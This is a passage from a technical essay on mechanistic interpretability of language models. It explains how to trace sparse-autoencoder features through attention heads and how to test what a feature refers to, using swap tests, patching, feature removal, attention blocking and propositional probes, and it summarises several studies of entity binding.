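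The two matches both add to a token's score. Suppose, for illustration, that the match for any name adds 1.5 and the match for an aunt's name adds 3. "Sally" then scores 4.5. If the text also mentioned a friend called Bob, his name would score only 1.5. With ten other tokens at 0, the softmax gives "Sally" a weight of 0.86 and "Bob" 0.04. Without the aunt match, "Sally" would also score 1.5, and its weight would drop to 0.24.

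The researchers made the corresponding change in the model by removing the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the key side of the heads with high loadings between the two tokens, which were between 3 and 10 per cent of all heads. They did this only where the heads compute attention scores, so the content available for copying stayed the same. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt.

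They suspect they needed so many heads because others compensate when one head stops attending. When they held the attention of the remaining heads fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough. A head may therefore have played a part even if disabling it alone has no effect.

Under the bound reading, "say Sally" at the second "Aunt" is a fact about whoever that word refers to. This happens to work here, since both mentions presumably refer to the same aunt. But the feature that selected the source, "name of aunt/uncle", is different from the feature whose content the heads copied, "Sally". Friedman and colleagues point out that the two can differ even more. A feature that responds to a preceding adjective may depend on position to find the word and on meaning to determine what is copied.

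Several matches can also operate at once. When the aunt was called Mary Sue and the text stopped at the second "Mary", query-side "Mary" features matched a key-side feature for "the token after Mary", and "name of aunt/uncle" features on the two sides matched each other. The two kinds of match interacted little. A list of features at "Sue" would include both kinds of key-side feature but wouldn't show that each had its own counterpart at "Mary".

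### When the source does not explain the result

A feature's content can change between its source position and the token where the feature is active. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (large), and the attribution graph contains edges from features for "small" to features for "large". Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carries these edges, and that features for "opposite" on the query side help direct them. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, the model began to predict "petit" or French words with a similar meaning. A trace from "large" would correctly lead to "small", but copying alone would not have produced "large".

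A question about bananas is harder to interpret. The researchers told the model to answer yes or no and asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", then "No" when they changed "yellow" to "red". They traced "Yes" back to a feature for "plausible properties of things" and "No" to one for "discordant statements".

Both features received strong input from the word "banana". Both lists of source features included "banana" itself and general features for nouns. The lists differed slightly, but the differences did not explain why one led to a plausible statement and the other to a discordant one.

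A group of attention heads that the researchers call *concordance heads* carried the edge in the yellow case, and another group, *discordance heads*, carried it in the red case. QK attributions showed why a different group attended from the colour to the banana in each case.

| Colour and fruit | Attention score of concordance heads | Attention score of discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| "yellow" with "banana" | Higher | Lower |
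| "red" with "banana" | Lower | Higher |

The heads seem to detect directly whether a banana and the colour in the question go together, and the result depends on which heads attend. The researchers had expected the model to determine the banana's colour first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

They tested this on the yellow question by strengthening one "red" feature and suppressing one "yellow" feature on the query side of both the concordance and discordance heads. Concordance heads then attended less to "banana", discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of even a single head could reverse an answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took stronger steering than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads, possibly because a statement must pass several checks to count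 as correct but can fail on any one.

The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". On the query side, "23" activated a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5, which raised the concordance heads' score with "5" and lowered it with "6". Kamath and colleagues call their account preliminary. They do not know how many kinds of agreement these heads can detect, or exactly which content at "banana" the OV circuits turn into a judgement.

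On the bound reading, the "discordant statements" feature describes how "red" and "bananas" fit together, rather than either word alone. Listing its sources without the attention heads would leave out the step that determines whether the words fit.

### A "Zambian" feature on the word "a"

Attribution can also help when a feature seems unrelated to the token where it is active. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku using features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose features span several layers. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

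The largest pair in the QK attribution was a "Zambian" feature at "a" and an "Ivory Coast" feature at "Ivory". If each feature described its own token's entity, the article "a" would be Zambian. The only earlier token related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. The researchers ranked all heads by how strongly they attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and found an earlier head whose OV circuit writes the "Zambian" features. This head had copied Zambian content to "a", where a later head used it.

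The match made sense given a known tendency of the later head. Luger and colleagues had written 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the head's attention from the country's name was stronger to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. Ivory Coast was the only other country in the passage about the trip.

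To check this account, the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and attention to "a" dropped from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it was 0.10. Across the other 51 African countries, the median was 0.27. Attention therefore depended on whether the place matched the "Zambian" feature, as the attribution had suggested.

A mismatch between countries is only part of the explanation, since Ivory Coast attracted far more attention than the median foreign country. The replacement tested only the link from "Ivory" to "a". For the link from "chikumbuso" to "a", the researchers report the attention and the content of the OV circuit, but they don't report testing it by changing the nonprofit's name or disabling the earlier head. Even so, searching the text for Zambian words or reading the feature list for "a" would not have revealed the connection between "a" and the nonprofit.

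### What a trace can miss

A trace can only include features that the dictionary contains. Kamath and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and found that heads attended to the correct option because "correct answer" features were active on its tokens. When they tried to trace how the model had identified 1945 as correct, error terms obscured the contributions from other positions. Error terms do show how much of an edge remains unexplained, which a list of features alone does not.

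Head loadings treat the attention weights as fixed. They do not predict what would happen if an interpreter changed " tall" to " short" in Alice's sentence, because the weights might change too. QK attribution partly addresses this by explaining the attention score, but it misses some information about position. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which change the comparison between two vectors according to the distance between their positions, so this information never appears among the residual stream's features.

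A position's attention weight depends on the scores at all other positions as well as its own, because the softmax normalizes across them. In the invented example, "Sally" had a score of 4.5 and a weight of 0.86. Adding another token with a score of 6 would reduce that weight to 0.18 without changing any of the feature pairs for "Sally".

Friedman and colleagues found this kind of competition in GPT-2 Small. One feature is active at "com" in web addresses because heads attend back to "://". If "twitter" also appears, it draws attention away from "://" and suppresses the feature. In first-layer tests, the researchers added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of texts that activated a feature. The more copies they added, the weaker the feature became. A feature's activity therefore depends partly on which words are absent, and a list of its sources would not include those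 words.

QK attributions, including negative ones, are also available for the competing positions, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Luger and colleagues note that they would miss a rule such as "attend to A if present, otherwise B" by studying one pair of tokens at a time.

**Content that an MLP computes after arrival.** Bogdan and Lindsey's steering suggested that MLP blocks compare the traits of adjacent characters at the position of the second. Suppose, as an invented example, that a feature for "these two people have opposite traits" has the activation

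$$\text{ReLU}(u + v - 1.5)$$

where $u$ = 1 comes from "uncool" in Alice's sentence and $v$ = 1 comes from "cool" in Bob's. The activation is 0.5. A small change in either input changes the activation by the same amount, so a gradient method credits each input with 1, for a total of 2. Removing either one would reduce the activation by only 0.5, to zero. The credits correctly identify two sources, but neither Alice nor Bob alone is the referent.

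When an MLP supplies a fact that is not in the text, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, a trace can lead only to the name that prompted the fact.

Attributions for individual prompts can explain each example without revealing the general rule an attention head follows. Another head that Luger and colleagues examined attends between the two tokens that make up a year, for instance from "776" back to "1" in 1776. Attributions for individual examples paired a feature for the last three digits with one for "1", which would fit every year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried the years in turn, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

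### Newer methods compared

Researchers disagree about which units to credit with moving content between positions. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained multi-token transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. When they allowed each feature to use only one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. They take this as evidence that several heads often move one piece of content together, in which case crediting a single head would be misleading.

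Their features show both where content comes from and where it goes. SAEs on attention outputs show only where it goes, and Jermyn and colleagues found them less helpful in attribution graphs than they expected. Neither method explains why a head attends where it does.

Chen and colleagues do not train a dictionary. Their method starts from the predicted word and assigns credit backwards, from each component to the earlier components that shaped its queries, keys and values, until it reaches the input tokens. The correct name received the most credit in 97 per cent of prompts when they followed all three, but in only 21 per cent when they followed the keys alone.

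Because the credit can be negative, the method also separates two mentions of the same name, which attribution by word alone would merge. In "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", both mentions of "Bob" could support predicting "Bob" again. The first received a credit of 22.2, on a scale where all positive credit adds up to 100, and the second received 7.3. When a text had no repeated name, the name in the second position received 23.9 towards its own prediction. The repetition seems to activate a mechanism that suppresses "Bob" and cancels most of the support from the second mention.

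The method has its own problem with chains, because the number of paths grows with depth and the credit on each shrinks. Chen and colleagues store only the 2,000 paths with the most credit. MLP blocks and early heads can accumulate high totals simply because many paths run through them. The method assigns credit to components and tokens but doesn't identify the content that moved. The researchers tested it only on this one kind of sentence, in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

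*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* takes the opposite approach and names the content in advance. The subspaces for order and for an item's identity that it found in binding tasks make it possible to divide the attention score for each position $i$:

$$\ell_i = \ell_i^{\text{order}} + \ell_i^{\text{identity}} + \ell_i^{\text{rest}}$$

The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B lists of items in lettered boxes and asked which box held a particular item. In one example, an attention head relied more on the item's identity than on its place in the list. Part of the score went to wrong boxes, with the order component favouring one and the identity component another. These errors would be easy to miss in the final attention weights.

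To test the two subspaces, the researchers swapped the key vectors' components in those subspaces between two boxes. Swapping both components moved most of the attention to the other box, while swapping components in random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The subspaces come from averages over contrasting examples, so this result is not evidence about SAE features. If the subspaces overlap, the division between them also depends on which one the researchers remove first.

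| Method | What receives credit | Does it explain the attention score? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | SAE features at every layer | Yes, by feature pairs | Error terms and competition between positions |
| Luger and colleagues | Crosscoder features, one head at a time | Yes, by feature pairs | Rules that hold beyond the example |
| Jermyn and colleagues | Multi-token transcoder features | No | Why the head attended there |
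| Friedman and colleagues | Pairs of SAE features, as rules | Partly | Later layers, which need more and longer rules |
| Chen and colleagues | Components and input tokens | Yes, by component | What the content is |
| *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* | Subspaces from averaged contrasts | Yes, for properties chosen in advance | Properties nobody thought to look for |

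SAEs at every layer would come closest to what an interpreter needs for the "tall" feature at the end of Bob's sentence, because they could identify both the trait and each position it passed through. None of these studies traced a trait from one person's description into another's, and Kamath and colleagues list entity binding among the applications they still want to try.

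## Testing a reading by changing the text or the activations

Even without a complete trace, an interpreter can test who the "tall" feature at the end of Bob's sentence describes. If it describes Alice, changing her description in the text should change the feature, and changing Bob's should not. This *swap test* takes only a few extra runs of the model and the SAE.

### Four swaps

In the original text, "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the feature is active at the last full stop. The interpreter changes one thing at a time and, after each change, measures the feature at the last full stop again. The four right-hand columns of the table give the expected result for each possible referent.

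| What changes | New text | Bob | Alice, as the previous entity | Somebody tall in the passage | The coming text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The entity at the position | "Alice is tall. Dan is shy." | Weakens | Stays | Stays | May weaken |
| The other entity | "Alice is kind. Bob is cool." | Stays | Weakens | Weakens | May weaken |
| The surrounding passage | "Alice is tall. Carol is kind. Bob is cool." | Stays | Weakens | Stays | May weaken |
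| The likely continuation | "Who should host the party?" in front, instead of "Who should play basketball?" | Stays | Stays | Stays | Weakens |

The last row compares two versions of the text, each with a question in front. An answer about basketball would probably mention height, while an answer about the party would not. The question has to come first because the causal mask prevents later text from affecting activations at earlier tokens, so adding "Carol is tall too." at the end would leave the feature unchanged.

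No single swap is enough to identify what a feature represents. Changing Alice's description from tall to kind weakens a feature for her height, but also one for "somebody here is tall". The sentence about Carol separates the two, because Alice is still in the passage but is no longer the previous entity. A feature that weakens when either Bob's or Alice's description changes may represent a relation between them, such as a contrast. A feature that never weakens may represent the full stop itself, or something else that all the texts share.

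Each swap also changes more than it should:

- A new name for Bob may split into several tokens, which shifts every later position. Bogdan and Lindsey avoided this by drawing names and traits from lists of single-token words.
- Making Alice kind removes "tall" from the text altogether. An interpreter could instead exchange two characters, as Bogdan and Lindsey did, and compare "Carol is kind. Alice is tall. Bob is cool." with the version in which Alice comes before Carol.
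- The sentence about Carol moves Alice further away, and some features fade with distance. A sentence about the weather adds the distance without adding a person.
- A question about basketball changes the topic as well as the likely answer, and may strengthen the model's representation of Alice's height.

A result may also depend on which people the text mentions. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, trained linear probes to identify which of two people, such as a doctor and a nurse, had acted on the other. They put each person in both roles and in both places in the sentence, so that word order did not reveal the role. When the same pairs appeared in training and testing, the probes were right at the last token at least 97.5 per cent of the time in all three models. On a pair absent from training, accuracy fell to 28.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected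 from guessing. The researchers attribute the below-chance result to the probing set-up, but it is still a reason to repeat a swap test with many names.

### Patching, removing and adding

Swapping parts of the text shows what a feature's activity depends on, but not how the model uses it. To test that, the interpreter has to change the activations and check how this affects the model's answer to a question, such as whether Alice and Bob have opposite traits.

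The crudest method is to patch the whole vector at one position. The interpreter runs the model on the text where Alice is kind, then copies the vector at the last full stop into the run where Alice is tall. If the answer changes, something at that position matters for the question, but it need not be the "tall" feature, because the vector also carries everything else that differs between the two texts. If the answer stays the same, the model may have used information from other positions, as Qwen3-32B did when asked whether anyone was tall.

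Removing one feature is more specific. Liu and Deng change a feature's strength inside the SAE, decode again and hold the rest of the forward pass fixed. In the invented example from the first section, the vector (1.1, 2.1) had the reconstruction (1.0, 2.0). Setting "tall" to zero and decoding gives (0, 2.0), which also lacks the 0.1 of coolness that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The fair comparison is therefore with a run on the unedited reconstruction, not with the original run. Alternatively, the interpreter can subtract only the feature's own contribution:

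$$x' = x - f_k(x)\, d_k$$

This gives (0.1, 2.1) and leaves the reconstruction error unchanged. If the answer changes, the model depends on this direction at this position. That doesn't show what the direction means, so the swap test is still necessary.

If removing a feature does not change the answer, the model may still normally use that feature, because later heads may compensate for the loss. For example, once the copy of Alice's height in Bob's sentence is gone, later heads might fetch her height from her own sentence. Other heads seemed to compensate in a similar way in Kamath and colleagues' "Sally" experiment. Holding the later heads' attention at its original values prevents one form of compensation.

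Adding the feature to a text in which nobody is tall tests whether it can produce the effect, but adding too much of it damages the model. When Bogdan and Lindsey steered too strongly, the model output "unknown" for Bob's trait. Even when steering more weakly, they tried both directions and took the difference, reasoning that general damage would affect both.

Another safeguard is to steer the model with equal strength in a direction that should have no effect. Dawlah and colleagues steered Gemma-3-27B-IT with a direction fitted to the role of a person in the sentence, then with one fitted to someone not mentioned in it. They measured how much each direction changed the roles the model assigned.

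| Strength of the push | Person in the sentence | Absent person |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | −0.013 | −0.016 |
| 128 | −0.057 | −0.056 |
| 256 | −0.181 | −0.216 |

An effect that grows more than tenfold as the push gets stronger would look convincing without the control. A failed push is also uninformative if the push was too weak, so the researchers required it to move the model's answer by at least 0.5 in log-odds. They concede that their edits may still have been too weak to affect the binding. A separate edit, meant to turn one person into another, had almost no effect in any of the three models.

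### Blocking attention between two positions

Blocking attention tests a route between two positions rather than a single position. In the chosen layers, the interpreter sets the weight $a_{ij}$ to zero so that position $i$ cannot copy anything from position $j$. The remaining weights rise because they must still add up to one. In the first section's example, " tall" had a weight of 0.55 and each of the other seven positions about 0.06. Blocking " tall" raises each of the others to 0.14. Copying more from those positions could affect the answer too, so the interpreter should also block a position that ought to be irrelevant.

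If only the block on " tall" changes the answer, the answer depends on something that passes directly between those two positions in those layers, but the test does not identify what. If the answer stays the same, the content may have taken another route, as it did in a study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

They wanted to know how a model finds the right item in a list such as who loves which food. They distinguish three mechanisms:

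- The *positional* mechanism finds the place in the list where the person in the question appears, and returns the food at that place.
- The *lexical* mechanism uses the person's name to find the food that goes with it.
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer from the answer to itself. For the question "Who loves tea?", the model copies a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea", and the question picks the pointer up from there.

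To separate the mechanisms, the researchers designed pairs of texts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer after patching.

| Place in the list | Original text | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

They copied the vector at the last position of the other text into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. The answer should now be "jam" if the vector carries "second place", "ale" if it carries "Ann", and "pie" if it carries a pointer to "pie". If the patch does nothing, the answer remains "tea".

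A vector that already contained the answer "pie" would give the same result as a pointer, so the researchers replaced "pie" with "cod", a word absent from the original text. The patched model did not answer "cod", which is expected if the vector held a pointer, since the pointer would have nothing to point to. One layer later, the same patch did produce "cod", because the vector by then contained the answer itself. A patch can therefore support different conclusions in adjacent layers.

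Across nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and end of a list. In the middle of lists with 20 groups, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of Gemma-2-2b-it's answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms contributed more. A formula combining all three mechanisms matched that model's probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using only place in the list scored 0.44, worse than treating every item as equally likely.

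Gur-Arieh and colleagues then blocked attention in layers 11 to 16 to find out how information about the word the question asks about reaches the last position. In "Which box is the medicine in?", that word is "medicine" and the token after it is "in".

| Blocked attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| From the last position to "medicine" | 37% |
| From the last position to "medicine" and to "in" | 8% |
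| From the last position to "in" only | about 97% |
| From the last position and from "in" to "medicine" | 6% |

The model gets most of the information directly from "medicine". When that path is blocked, the model can still answer some questions using what "in" has copied from "medicine". If the researchers had blocked only "in", they would have seen a drop of one point and might have concluded that "in" held nothing useful.

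The bound reading cannot explain this spillover, since "in" does not name anything. Feng and Steinhardt's patching had also located binding information both at a name and at the token after it. Neither result comes from SAE features, but spillover is a likely explanation when "medicine" appears on the feature list for "in". An interpreter who blocks or patches an entity should therefore include the token after it.

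Blocking also supported the distinction between the mechanisms. When the answer came first in its group, cutting off the question's word from its earlier mention and from the token after that mention lowered accuracy to 6 per cent, which is consistent with the model having to pick up a pointer there. When the lexical mechanism could supply the answer, accuracy was still 86 per cent after the question's word was cut off from the correct answer in every layer, because the word itself is enough to start the search.

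### Decoding who has which attribute

Swaps and patches test one reading at a time. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, instead decode whole statements, such as "Alice lives in Laos", from the activations. Their *propositional probes* work in two steps:

1. Separate probes for names, countries, occupations and foods check every position for a known value. Each value has an averaged direction, and the probe reports nothing if no direction matches well enough.
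2. For each country, occupation or food, an algorithm picks the name whose vector is most strongly bound to it.

The second step relies on the binding tags from Feng and Steinhardt's earlier work. For the vectors $x_s$ and $x_t$ at two positions, the strength of binding is

$$d(x_s, x_t) = x_s^{\top}\, U S^2 U^{\top} x_t$$

where $U$ contains 50 directions that carry tags and $S$ weights them. If the tags on "Alice" and "Laos" are both (1, 0) and those on "Bob" and "Peru" are both (0, 1), then with equal weights Laos matches Alice and not Bob. The pairing comes from a comparison of two positions, which no feature list for a single position contains.

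To find the 50 directions, the researchers took a text about two people and moved the tags on the two names to their midpoint, then did the same for the two countries. The model could now only guess who lived where. They nudged the names apart along a direction $x$ and the countries apart along a direction $y$, and measured the probability $F(x, y)$ of a correct answer. The matrix of second derivatives

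$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x, y)$$

shows which pairs of directions restore the binding together. Exchanging the top 50 directions between two names also exchanged the model's answers about them, so these directions affect what the model does.

The researchers tested the probes on Tulu-2-13b, with texts that each contained six facts about two people. They scored the result by dividing the number of correct statements by the number of statements in either the probe's list or the true list.

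| Text | Probes | Questions to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple templates | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish translations of the stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Spanish, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.68 | 0.00 |

The last two rows matter most. In them, the model gave false answers while its activations still supported mostly correct statements. When random directions replaced the 50, the score on templates was 0.33. A probe would get the same score if it found every name and attribute but paired half of them wrongly, with 3 correct statements out of 9 different ones. Detecting which concepts are present is therefore not enough to recover the correct statements. The probes were also less reliable than the scores suggest, since they recovered all six facts for only 55 per cent of the stories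 and 26 per cent of the translations.

The method depends on lists of values the researchers chose in advance, and it did not clearly separate the second person from the third in a text about three people. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises two general problems with probes. Training a probe requires knowing the truth about the situation, and a probe's success shows that the model has the information, not that it uses it. Exchanging the tags partly addresses the second problem.

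Feng and colleagues also infer the relation from the kind of attribute. They read any country as "lives in", so their probes could not distinguish where someone lives from where they were born. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, address this with texts that give each person both a birthplace and a home. In the middle layers of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they found a few directions that encode the order numbers of the entity and the relation. When projected onto two of these directions, the attributes form a grid with one cell for each combination of entity and relation.

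When the researchers moved the activation at "Berlin" across this grid, the model was most likely to answer "Berlin" while the activation was in its own cell. The grid's directions come from regression, not from an SAE. Disturbing the activations along these directions reduced accuracy, whereas doing so along random directions had little or no effect. But a cell represents only something like "second entity, second relation", so the interpreter still has to look up who came second.

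Probes on Llama-3.1-70B in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) indicate that the last token does not consistently encode what every box contains after a series of moves. Dawlah and colleagues tested a readout that rewrites a vector as a short sum of directions, each tied to a word in the vocabulary. This is similar to a list of SAE features, although the directions come from their average effect on the model's output. Probes on this readout identified who had acted on whom only 57 to 59 per cent of the time, and did slightly better on random subspaces of the same size. Probes on what the readout left out were 94.9 to 98.4 per cent accurate. An interpreter could therefore find "doctor", "nurse" and "treat" on such a list with hardly any trace of who treated whom, even though the vector contained that information.

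Even so, removing the ten strongest of these directions at the person's token in Gemma-3-27B-IT lowered accuracy on roles from 99 to 74 per cent. Removing random directions did almost no damage specific to roles. The other two models showed no such damage, and the researchers can't tell whether size or instruction tuning explains the difference.

### From promoted tokens to full patching

Most of these tests are unnecessary for most features. In order of cost, an interpreter could proceed as follows:

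1. Read the tokens that the feature promotes, and check which words the causal mask allows to reach its position. This needs no new run.
2. Make the four swaps, with several sets of names.
3. Trace the feature's sources by attribution, if dictionaries exist for the earlier layers.
4. Remove the feature and check the answer to the question of interest. Then add it to a text that lacks it. Compare both results with an irrelevant feature at the same strength.
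5. Block attention to the suspected source, alone and together with the token after it.
6. Patch whole positions, singly and in combination, over many texts for which rival explanations predict different answers. For one of their analyses, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made 150 patches for each of 8,000 combinations, or 1.2 million in all.

Suppose an SAE lists five features at the last full stop of "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", and the first two steps give these invented results:

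| Label | Promoted tokens | Swaps | Likely referent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "full stop" | No coherent group | Never weakens | The token itself |
| "character sketch" | No coherent group | Never weakens | The passage or the token |
| "cool" | No coherent group | Weakens when Dan replaces Bob | Bob |
| "tall" | No coherent group | Weakens when Alice is kind, or when Carol comes between | Alice |
| "Carol" | " Carol", " Caroline" | Weakens when Dan replaces Bob | The next name |

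The swaps alone would suggest that the "Carol" feature is about Bob. The promoted tokens are better explained by the model predicting that the names will continue in alphabetical order, a pattern that "Dan" breaks. In a late layer, this quick check of the promoted tokens is usually enough if the model has separate embedding and unembedding tables. If the tables are shared, the feature might only record the word "Carol", but that word has not appeared here.

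The reading "character sketch" needs to be tested on one more text, because the swaps all kept both the full stops and the descriptions of people. If the feature is not active in "The valve is shut. The tank is full.", it responds to the kind of passage rather than to full stops.

The swaps give an interpreter enough evidence not to read the "tall" feature at Bob's position as a description of Bob. To claim that the model uses Alice's height to compare her with Bob, the interpreter would also need to remove the feature at that position and compare the result with a control. Claiming that the model never uses the feature there would require patching the position under many different questions, both with Alice's own sentence available and with it blocked.
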